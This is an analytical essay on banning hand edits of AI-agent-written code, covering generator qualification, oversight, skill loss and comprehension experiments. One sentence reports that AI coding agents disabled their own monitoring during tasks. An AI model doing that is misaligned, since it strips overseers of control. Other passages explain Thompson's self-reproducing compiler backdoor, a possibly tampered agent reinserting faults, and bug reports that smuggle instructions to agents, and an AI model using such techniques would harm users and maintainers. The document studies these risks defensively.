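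DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools. An FAA research report from that period found that companies didn't know how to show that a tool was deterministic. When asked for proof, one vendor cited more than 6,000 models already built with its tool. The FAA had offered a looser interpretation, under which a tool's output could vary if engineers could show that every variation was correct, but this didn't apply to tools that affect the final executable program.

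The report also listed what had helped the few qualified generators pass. The code they wrote was very simple, just a sequence of calls to a library that people had written by hand and fully verified. The generators also had to produce no code if something went wrong.

Many projects reviewed the generated code instead of relying on a qualified generator. Denney and Fischer reported in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* (2009) that the code generators used at NASA were typically unqualified, so engineers still had to review and fully test their output. Qualification applied to one project and one version of the generator, so a team that upgraded partway through lost the benefit. NASA's *SWE-146* requires managers of the agency's software projects to plan to verify generated code by the same standards as handwritten code.

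Another possibility is to qualify only a smaller, separate program that checks the tool's results. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated this for model checkers, complex tools that search a system's possible states for errors. The model checker would write out a proof of its result, and the smaller program would check the proof.

Qualifying a code generator provides evidence only about the code it writes, so if an engineer changes a line afterward, someone has to review that line separately. A ban on hand edits therefore keeps the code covered by the qualification, as well as preventing edits from being overwritten, but the first benefit exists only where there is good evidence about the generator. NASA requires managers to have a policy on manual changes and to keep the generator's input, its output and any modifications to that output under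 version control, but this requirement doesn't ban hand edits.

### Tracing generated code back to the model

An auditor who does read generated code needs to know where each line came from. A generator can help by labeling its output with the part of the model responsible. For the till, it might write:

```python
total = sum(prices)           # model: Basket/AddPrices
tax = round(total * 0.20, 2)  # model: Basket/RoundTax
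```

Someone investigating a tax of 0.59 could follow the label to `RoundTax` in the model, and from there to the shop's rounding rule. A line without a label might be code that nobody asked for. If no line is labeled with a given part of the model, the generator may have left that part out. These checks depend on the generator turning each part of the model into a recognizable piece of code and labeling it correctly.

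Optimization can make the pieces hard to recognize. Denney and Fischer describe generated code in which variables have new names, one variable serves several purposes and separate loops have become one. *Towards Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in Flight Control Software*, a 2011 evaluation of CompCert, explains that engineers had been compiling flight-control software without optimization, which kept the machine-level code similar in structure to the source code and even to the original models. The evaluation proposed relying on CompCert's proof so that engineers could turn optimization on. A follow-up, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, relied on both the proof and additional information from the compiler.

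Denney and Fischer's tool, AutoCert, links lines of generated code to proofs, because a label showing where a line came from can't show whether it is right. Engineers give the tool requirements, for example that a certain variable holds a spacecraft's velocity in a particular coordinate system. AutoCert looks for coding patterns typical of generators and uses them to work out what each piece of code should establish. It then passes the resulting logical claims to an automated prover. A reviewer can select a line to see every claim that depends on it, or a claim to see the lines it depends on.

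AutoCert also writes the formal requirements out in English so that reviewers can notice errors in the formalization. It needs no access to the generator's internals, but it depends on the generator writing code in a regular style. Denney and Fischer expected it to save reviewers substantial effort. They also cautioned that engineers who only had a black box verify selected properties would be replacing trust in the generator with trust in the verifier.

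### Thompson's compromised compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler could hide a deliberate fault from anyone who read only source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used the example of its login program. The attack relies on the fact that programmers often write a compiler in its own language and use the existing version to compile the next one. It has three steps:

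1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source.

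From then on, the installed compiler puts both changes back whenever someone uses it to compile the clean source. The login program accepts the secret password, but neither program's source contains any trace of the changes. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that an attacker could also target an assembler, a program loader or processor microcode.

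The other checks don't easily catch this fault. A test suite would miss it unless a test happened to use the secret password. A proof about the compiler's source wouldn't apply to an executable that doesn't match that source. Translation validation could detect the addition by comparing the compiled login program with its source, but only if nobody had compromised the validator too.

The main later answer is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler set out in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler may contain different machine instructions from the suspect one, but it should behave as the source prescribes. The investigator then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, this second result should match the suspect compiler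 byte for byte.

The comparison works only if compilation is deterministic, because otherwise the outputs could differ even if nobody had tampered with the compiler. The second compiler also mustn't contain the same hidden changes. A match then establishes that the executable corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source, because a backdoor written openly in it would pass the test.

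## The arguments for and against correcting only through the agent

Programmers who use a compiler correct the source code and leave the output alone, and some teams want to treat a coding agent's code the same way. *Humans Architect The System, AI Writes The Code* (Stack, 2026) describes a company that refuses any pull request written by a person. Stack argues that the team should improve "the generator", meaning the agents and their instructions, instead of repeatedly fixing what they produce. Supporters of such a ban think it helps a team prevent errors, while critics think it makes people worse at finding them. Others think it hardly matters who types a correction, as long as people control what the software is for and when it is released.

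### The case for the ban

A hand edit corrects one mistake but not its cause. Suppose the shop's programmer corrects the tax calculation directly in the till's code. A month later, somebody asks the agent to build a checkout for the shop's website. Nothing in the agent's instructions mentions rounding, so it may round the tax on each item again. If the programmer had put the rule and a test into the harness, the agent would have been more likely to get the checkout right.

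In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes a habit of trying to engineer a way to prevent each mistake an agent makes from happening again. The solution may be a line in the agent's instruction file or a new tool, such as a script that runs a selected group of tests. Hashimoto reports that each line in one project's instruction file addresses a bad behavior, and that the file "almost completely resolved them all", but gives no counts.

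Supporters argue that a ban on correcting software directly makes it hard to avoid asking what the agent lacks. In Lopopolo's account of the OpenAI team, engineers could make progress only by getting the agent to do the work, so when it failed they asked what capability was missing. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, calls the team's rule a "forcing function", a constraint that pushes people to do something they might otherwise put off.

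One objection is that Hashimoto still writes code by hand and improves the harness anyway. The ban on hand edits also doesn't by itself stop a team from dictating one-line fixes to the agent. Supporters can reply that people in a hurry take the quickest route. Writing a rule feels like a lot of extra work when typing a fix takes ten seconds, but it adds little when every fix already requires an instruction, a wait and a review. This claim is plausible, and researchers could test it by counting how often teams with and without the ban follow a correction with a new test or rule. No known study has done so.

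The ban may also get people to write down what they know. Lopopolo points out that an agent can't use knowledge that exists only in chat threads, documents stored elsewhere or people's heads, so the OpenAI team kept moving such knowledge into the codebase. People benefit too, since a colleague who joins three months later would otherwise lack the same information. In the shop, the accountant knew to round on the total, but the programmer had never seen that rule.

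Written rules can become a burden. Lopopolo's team first tried one big instruction file, which took up some of the limited text a model can consider at once. Agents missed important constraints, and people stopped maintaining the file. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to separate documents. It also added linters, programs that check files against fixed rules, and an agent that looks for outdated documentation. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check. This addresses the complaint about clutter, but it gives people more tools and checks to understand.

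The remaining argument is that a correction made through an agent leaves a record of its reason. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "intent debt" to mean missing or outdated records of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. She recommends recording these when people make the decision, because recovering them later can be impossible. A change typed by hand into the tax calculation shows what changed, but an instruction to the agent must at least describe what the programmer wants.

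But an instruction doesn't have to include a reason. "Round tax once, on the basket total" gives no reason for choosing the total, and a programmer who types the fix can give one in the message that Git stores with the change. The ban's advantage is that some description exists even when the programmer is careless, provided the team keeps its instructions. A team that wants reasons has to ask for them under either arrangement. Storey suggests short decision records of what the team decided, why, and what it chose not to do.

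Stack also defends the ban as a security measure. The company accepts bug reports and design proposals from outsiders but no code, because Stack cannot reliably tell a well-formed contribution from a hostile one. This is a good reason to reject outsiders' code, but it doesn't require the company's own programmers to stop writing code themselves. Accepting bug reports also leaves the company open to attack, since a hostile report could contain instructions meant for the agent that reads it.

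### The case against the ban

#### Understanding that documents don't carry

If the important knowledge about a program can't be written down, the ban's supporters are wrong to expect the harness to hold it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that code and documents are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in a sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

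Naur claims that a programmer's theory goes beyond the documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, justify why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly when someone asks for a change. To make a change well, the programmer has to see which existing features the new demand resembles. Naur thinks people recognize such similarities as they recognize faces or tunes, without criteria they could turn into rules.

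Naur's main example is a compiler that group A had built and group B wanted to extend for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that ignored facilities group A had documented at length, and that would have ruined the compiler's simple design. Each time, group A spotted the problem immediately and proposed a simple solution within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

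The till could deteriorate in the same way. An agent could fix the missing penny by rounding the total, or by still rounding each item and subtracting a correction at the end. Both could charge the right tax, but the second would make the next change harder, and only someone who understands the till would know to reject it.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, contrary to Naur, that the theory of a program has to live outside anyone's mind because coding agents retain nothing between sessions. It places the theory mainly in the code, where people can inspect, run and verify it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) similarly holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. It also notes that if Naur is right, the programmer alone has to hold the theory, because a session doesn't change the model.

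Agents need a written theory of the program, but people may not be able to write one. Group B had excellent documents and still went wrong. But this was one project, which Naur either took part in or heard about from people who had, and a current agent might use the documents better than group B did. Even then, the person who has to decide whether the agent is right would need to understand the program.

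A better objection comes from Naur's own example. Group A corrected group B's designs by reviewing them, much as a person might correct an agent, and apparently did it very well. But group A had built the compiler. Naur says newcomers can't acquire a theory just by reading the code and documents. They have to work closely with people who already have it and do the relevant things under supervision, like someone learning an instrument. The main disagreement is over whether instructing an agent counts as doing the relevant things, and Naur's examples can't settle it.

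Naur also advises a team that has inherited a program nobody understands to throw the code away and solve the problem afresh. Agents make this much less work. But Naur recommended it because a new team would build its own theory while writing the new program, and the team may learn little if an agent writes it. Storey is more hopeful and suggests that a team might recover some understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or design elements.

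#### Cognitive debt

Storey's "cognitive debt" is a modern version of Naur's concern. It is the loss of shared understanding across a team, as distinct from technical debt, which is in the code. In a blog post, Storey (2026) describes a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how parts of the system were supposed to work together.

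In the later paper, Storey explains how agents could speed up the loss. Writing code from scratch, even badly, forces developers to build at least a partial picture of how it works. They may accept the same code from an AI without building that picture. Storey distinguishes leaving a limited task to a tool, as people do with a spell-checker, from "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. She cites a finding by Shaw and Nave that surrender inflates people's confidence even when the AI is wrong. A team in that state could approve changes without realizing that it doesn't understand them.

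Some readers of the blog post replied that this was just bad engineering. In a follow-up, Storey (2026) credits Michael Würsch and others with the view that clear specifications, rigorous reviews, tests and documentation should prevent the loss. Storey agreed in principle but answered that AI lets a system grow faster than people can understand it, so even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately. Documents also help only if people keep using them.

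The student team is an anecdote without a comparison group, and Storey doesn't say that its members had stopped typing code. Storey's remedies don't require typing. They include making sure at least one person fully understands each AI-generated change before it ships, and holding walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. A team could do all this under the ban. Typing code doesn't guarantee understanding either. Storey notes that developers copied solutions from websites without understanding them long before agents. Cognitive debt is therefore a stronger argument against skipping review than against the ban.

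Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe-GUIDE*, point out that developers can't decide whether to accept or redirect an agent's change unless they know enough to judge where it fits and what else it may affect. Allowing corrections only through the agent could weaken that judgment, and therefore oversight, if it leads people to stop investigating faults.

#### Practice that supervisors lose

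In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a similar problem among people who run automated factories and power stations. She observes that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who only watch lose the practice they need to take over. Their manual skills deteriorate, and they develop knowledge of the process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. They also find it harder to recall what they know if they rarely need it.

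Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Teams that ban hand edits today may likewise depend on programmers who learned by writing code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and warns that some users may never develop the basic skills needed to supervise them.

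Watching is also difficult. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking for. Even a skilled operator has trouble if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, since it is then unclear whose decision to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Bainbridge argued that if people have to check the details, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and reviewers can presumably approve diffs just as inattentively.

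A programmer has one advantage over a plant operator, because a diff doesn't change while somebody reads it, and a reviewer who doesn't understand it can reject it. Bainbridge's hardest cases were processes that nobody can simply shut down, such as an aircraft in flight. An unmerged change can be left unmerged, though a fault in software that is already taking payments is closer to those cases. The ban also means that nobody has to take over writing the code, so it may not matter if that skill fades.

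Finding the fault still matters, and Bainbridge's argument covers diagnosis as well as manual control. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that agents automate all four stages of a task, from gathering information to acting on it, which is the case in which theory predicts the heaviest burden for supervisors. The ban requires people to hand over only the last stage, though they may hand over the others too.

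One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Hashimoto does something similar, giving up practice in tasks delegated to an agent while still building skill in tasks done by hand. The ban rules out this kind of practice on the real product. Where hands-on control was impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A team under the ban could use a copy of the codebase as a simulator. A programmer would write a correction by hand, compare it with the agent's and throw the handwritten version away.

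*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) proposes comparable exercises for students who use agents. The students work through some methods without treating them as a black box, look for errors the teacher has planted, and take weekly quizzes to keep the skill from fading. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether this approach works, and there is reason for doubt because airline pilots' manual flying skills decayed even with far more training than the exercises provide.

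#### Relying on the agent to correct itself

A programmer who types a correction doesn't depend on the agent to make it. Under the ban, the agent interprets the instruction, makes the change and often reports on whether it worked, so a fault in the agent can affect the correction as well as the original code. On the OpenAI team, agents also write the tests, the review comments and the tools that release the product. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them while doing coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

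The fault could also be deliberate. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) compares agents with Thompson's compromised compiler. An attacker who tampered with the model, the service that runs it or the machine it works on could affect every program the agent generates. If people then asked the same agent to remove the fault, it could put the fault back.

Supporters of the ban can answer that people keep a veto that doesn't depend on the agent, and can have an agent from another company make or check the correction. Both help, but a veto can only return the software to an earlier state, and two agents may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

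Supporters of correcting only through the agent can also point out that a hand edit isn't fully independent, because it passes through an editor and a compiler. This is true, but programmers have much better evidence about compilers than about agents, including test suites, proofs and comparisons between unrelated products.

To stay independent of the agent, people need to be able to edit the code by hand, but they don't have to do so every day. A team could ban hand edits in ordinary work and allow them when the agent is unavailable or under suspicion. This would answer most of the objection if somebody still knew the code well enough to make those edits, but people who rarely work on the code by hand may lose that knowledge, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

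### The case that typing is beside the point

Both sides of this argument may be giving too much weight to who writes the code. A shop owner who can't program can still control the till by deciding what it should charge, checking receipts and refusing to use a version that gets them wrong. In the tax example, the accountant found the error and the shop chose the rounding rule, and neither wrote any code.

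Morris gives a general version of this view. People run the "why loop", in which they turn ideas into working software and learn from the result, because they are the ones who want that software. Code and tests are means to that end and belong to the "how loop". Morris thinks people should design and manage the how loop without inspecting everything it produces. But Morris also says well-structured code still matters, because agents work faster and get stuck less often in it.

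For Stack, people control the software through gates. After building the product, the company's process installs it in a separate repository and runs it as a user would. A merged change doesn't automatically reach customers. If agents still disagree about a plan after five rounds, a person decides. People also decide what to build, which Stack describes as the new bottleneck.

Controlling software through goals is difficult because people often don't know what they need to specify. The shop had no written rounding rule because nobody had realized it needed one. Storey notes that AI systems accept vague requests, fill in the gaps and produce plausible results that may not be what people wanted. If nobody reads the code, a customer may be the first to discover such a gap.

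Monperrus suggests finding gaps earlier with a comparison like the one Yang and colleagues used on compilers. Two engineers or two language models independently implement the same specification, a written description of what the software should do. If the two programs behave differently, the specification is ambiguous. As with compilers, the comparison misses any mistake that both programs share.

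The evidence can be weak too. Böckeler notes that the measures in OpenAI's account concern the code's internal quality and maintainability, and finds no description of how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. Code that passes every linter can still calculate tax incorrectly. Defenders of correcting only through the agent can reply that better evidence is needed, such as tests whose expected results the accountant worked out independently, and that writing the code by hand wouldn't provide it. Böckeler adds that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it.

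That reply is persuasive about typing code but less so about reading it. Someone still has to choose test cases that would reveal faults and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. An accountant can do this more easily for a tax calculation than for a security flaw or a database failure. For those problems, the people in charge of releasing the software need some of the understanding that Naur and Bainbridge feared people would lose.

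### Testing the comparison with code generators

The advice never to edit a generator's output depends on four conditions. Conventional generators and compilers meet them well enough for the advice to make sense, at least when people can express everything they need in the source. Coding agents mostly don't meet them, although a harness can partly make up for this.

| Condition | Conventional generator | Coding agent | What a harness can restore |
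|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | Usually | No | A log of each run and a saved copy of the code |
| The input has a precise meaning | Yes | Only where people make it precise | Exact requirements in the form of tests and other automatic checks |
| The output traces to the input | Often | Not line by line | A link between each change and the request for it |
| A correction at the source survives regeneration | Yes | Not reliably | Survival of whatever a gate checks |

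#### Same input, same output

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software running it usually picks among them partly at random. The same instruction can therefore produce different code each time, even if the model hasn't changed. Monperrus advises teams to fix the model version, generate code in a controlled environment and log each run in full. The logs let an investigator see what happened, but these steps don't guarantee that a second run would produce the same code. The practical solution is to save the code and build the product from that copy instead of having the agent generate it again.

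#### A precise meaning

The instruction that the tax on a basket was "a penny too high" allowed for both proper rounding and always rounding down. Two exact tests rule out both the original error and rounding down. The original error fails a test that expects a tax of 0.59 on three items at 0.99, and rounding down fails a test that expects 0.20 on a single item. These tests still specify the tax on only two baskets. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* argues that rules a machine can check keep or increase their value as agents spread, because they give agents automatic feedback.

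#### Tracing output to input

A code generator can label a line with the part of the source model that produced it, but an agent's code depends on the request, the instruction file, any other files it read and everything the language model learned in training. The agent can add a comment explaining a line, but someone has to check the comment too. Stack's process takes each change from an issue through a plan to a pull request, which records why the team wanted the change but doesn't explain every line. Monperrus suggests working backward from the code to check whether the specification describes each external call and each response to an error. Any that it doesn't describe is a gap, but someone has to read the code to find it.

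#### Corrections that last

When programmers correct a generator's template, the next run applies the correction everywhere. A new line in an agent's instruction file only makes the right behavior more likely, which is why Hashimoto's "almost" matters. A gate is more dependable, though only for what it checks. If the three-item test blocks every change that fails it, no agent can bring back the old calculation without changing or bypassing the test.

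#### Regenerating code from a specification

Monperrus thinks the comparison with compilers holds well enough for the specification to become the source and the code to become disposable. Reviewers would then examine the specification, and teams could recreate the code whenever they liked. Monperrus supports this with a small experiment. A language model wrote a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, and Claude Code turned it into a working program with no manual edits. The new program then received the same specification and produced another version of itself. In Monperrus's notation, where `s` is the specification and `F` is the process of implementing it:

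```text
agent0 = F(s, Claude Code)
agent1 = F(s, agent0)
```

Both programs satisfied the specification in manual checks. But writing `F` as a mathematical function assumes that the same specification and agent always produce the same program, which isn't true of agents. Two programs can satisfy the same specification and still differ in everything it leaves out. The experiment also didn't include a correction. Testing whether one survives would require changing a sentence in the specification, regenerating the program and checking that nothing else had changed. Monperrus acknowledges that the specification was simple, that scaling to 10,000 words or more is an open question, and that older or smaller models failed at the task.

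Monperrus cites the OpenAI team's product as an industrial case in which the code can be regenerated and the documentation is the stable part. Lopopolo calls the documentation the "system of record" but doesn't report regenerating the product from it. Lopopolo also says that agents copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones, so the existing code was part of their input. An agent starting from the documents alone would have had less information and might have built something quite different.

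#### What this means for hand edits

Agents work from existing code, so a hand edit changes the source as well as the output. The edit stays until somebody changes it, and an agent may copy it elsewhere. The practical reasons for leaving a generator's output alone, overwriting and loss of qualification, therefore do not apply. If a team started regenerating its code from a specification, hand edits could again be overwritten and would need the same protection they needed with older generators.

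People have more reason to read an agent's code than a compiler's output, because they have less assurance that the code follows from what they asked for. The comparison with compilers also supports a weaker rule than a ban on manual edits, namely that no one should correct only the output. A programmer who types the new tax calculation and adds the three-item test has protected the correction as well as one who has an agent do both. A team could require the test and let either the programmer or the agent make the changes.

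## Experiments on understanding when an agent writes the code

Naur, Storey and Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that people understand a system less once they stop doing the work themselves. Several recent experiments test this on programmers, mostly by comparing what people know about code after writing it with what they know after an AI writes it for them. The results mostly support the expectation, but the experiments are small and short. They also compare people who write most of the code with people who write little of it, whereas a team considering a ban on hand edits already has an agent write most of its code.

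### How researchers measure comprehension

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they set tasks that are hard to do without it. For the shop's till, they could hide the code and ask the programmer which of two equivalent lines it contains. They could show the rounding line and ask what it is for, or what the till would charge if someone changed it. They could also plant an error and time how long the programmer takes to find it, or ask the programmer to add a discount.

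Someone can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. A programmer may know exactly what a line does and forget its wording within an hour. Auditors can usually look at the code, so recalling it matters less to them than explaining it, predicting its behavior and finding its faults. Adding a feature is closest to everyday work, but success depends on how good the existing code is as well as how well the person understands it.

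Testing how well people understand their own code is difficult because each person writes different code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a published survey of 95 comprehension experiments and found none that tested participants on code they had written.

### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a language model write questions about each participant's code. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn.

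The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both using the model GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Afterward, the students answered 12 questions that nobody had told them to expect. They could see none of their code except the snippets in the questions. One question concerned the text announcing whose turn it was, which the program located by an identifier. If someone renamed the identifier on the page but not in the program, what would happen? (The text would never update.)

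| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. The first three differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps that big.

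Agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when they had to pick out their own code. That task tests memory, so people who typed their code have an obvious advantage. The third row matters more for oversight, because the students had the code in front of them and agent users still misjudged its purpose more than a third of the time.

The last row is just as relevant, since reviewers constantly have to predict what a change will do. The two groups scored about the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people working with agents still understand how the website behaves. Both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so the questions weren't easy enough for everyone to get full marks. But each student answered only three of them, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

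Agent users also had more code to understand, with main program files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Among agent users, those with shorter files tended to score higher. The researchers found that the gap in comprehension didn't come from agent users completing more of the task, but they report no such check for the length of the code. Agent users also finished sooner, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up if they had used the time they saved to read the code.

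The students were fairly good judges of their own understanding. Those who rated it higher generally scored higher, and chatbot users rated themselves higher than agent users did. This is more encouraging than the finding Storey cites, that people who surrender their thinking to an AI become overconfident. But agent users still preferred the agent, and one student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

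#### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone now had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier scored about four percentage points higher than the others, but the margin of error ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate two effects behind this result. The agent had left its users with more complete games, which added about 18 points in the second task, but their weaker comprehension took away about 20. The researchers assigned the assistants at random but couldn't assign comprehension, so some of those 20 points may reflect other differences between students, such as motivation. The model did adjust for scores on a web programming quiz that everyone took at the start.

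Among chatbot users, students with better scores on that quiz built better games. Nearly all the agent users built good games, including those who scored low and understood their code less well. A manager who saw only the agent users' finished games couldn't have identified which students were able to check them.

### Whether students who edited by hand understood more

None of the agent users were barred from editing the code themselves. But Balepur and colleagues recorded how these users handled the agent's edits, which seems to allow a comparison between those who typed corrections and those who didn't.

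| What students did with the agent's edits | Average comprehension | Average background score | Students | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 0.615 | 0.603 | 6 | 5% |
| Overrode the edits by typing changes or clicking "Reject" | 0.661 | 0.682 | 15 | 32% |
| Accepted all the edits at once | 0.664 | 0.669 | 20 | 49% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 0.777 | 0.714 | 7 | 14% |

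Students who overrode edits understood no more than those who accepted everything in one click. The two groups' scores differed by only 0.003, and a single question was worth 0.083. This doesn't show that hand editing is useless, because the second row combines typing a correction with rejecting an edit. The ban forbids only the first, so this row can't show the ban's effect.

The groups also overlap. There were 27 agent users, but the rows add up to 48, so many students appear more than once. A student who rewrote one edit and accepted the rest counts toward two averages.

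The students also chose how to work. Some may have typed corrections because they understood the code well, others because the agent had broken the game and they were stuck. If hand editing improved understanding but mostly struggling students did it, the benefit might not appear in the average score. The students' choice could also explain the high score for accepting edits file by file. That score comes from seven students, who also had the highest background scores and may have reviewed each file because they could already follow it.

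Balepur and colleagues also compared these behaviors while controlling for background scores. They estimated that a student who overrode every edit would score 0.21 lower than an equally prepared student who always accepted edits file by file, and that a student who always accepted everything at once would score 0.16 lower. It seems more likely that students overrode edits when things were going badly than that correcting or rejecting the agent's work reduced their comprehension. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and give no margins of error for these estimates.

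Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 0.84 if the four question types count equally. Balepur and colleagues suggest that current ways of reviewing code may never replace writing it as a way to understand it. Seven students using one review screen are weak evidence for that, and interfaces that require more from reviewers might help them understand the code better.

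The students' prompts also matter because, under the ban, people can get a correction made only by instructing the agent. Nearly 80% of the prompts copied the task's requirements, and students who did this averaged 0.654 on comprehension. Nine students put requirements into code terms, for example by naming the page tag where a message should appear. They averaged 0.743, with similar background scores. A request for a correction can likewise specify the change ("round tax once, on the basket total") or only describe the symptom ("the tax is a penny too high"). But writing the more precise prompt requires some knowledge of the code, so these students may have understood their code better beforehand.

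### Experiments with less autonomous assistants

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about a new tool when an AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request.

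Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect size was 0.74, and the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Unlike Balepur's students, these participants knew that a quiz was coming, and those with the assistant still learned less.

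The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by working through those errors on their own. If so, their result supports Bainbridge's point that people keep the ability to diagnose faults only by practicing it.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it.

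| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the result | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
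| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The four people who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors got the lowest scores and took the longest. A careless team under the ban might work this way. But the two people with the highest scores had also let the assistant write their code, and then asked it questions until they understood the code, which the ban also allows. These groups are far too small to show that either habit caused the scores, and people who were already confused may have asked for more fixes. In Balepur's results, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project had a low average comprehension score, 0.635, which doesn't fit the pattern.

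Nine participants pasted in the assistant's code, and another nine copied it out by hand. Their quiz scores did not differ notably, which suggests that retyping code doesn't teach much. Correcting code involves more than copying, however, because the person has to find the faulty line and decide what should replace it.

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no significant loss of comprehension when students used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it, while their comprehension scores were 52% without it and 48% with it. The students already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which should have raised their second comprehension score. An experiment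 with 15 people could also easily miss a real loss. Oertel and colleagues cite another small experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, that found no major difference among 21 participants.

While using Copilot, the students who understood the application better switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as the others. They also spent about twice the share of their time writing code. Qiao and colleagues counted pasting Copilot's answers and accepting its suggestions as writing, so this doesn't clearly support hand editing.

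### Whether people who understand less find fewer errors

A low quiz score matters for oversight mainly if it means that people miss faults. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and produced another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The experimenter then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus, in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

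| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

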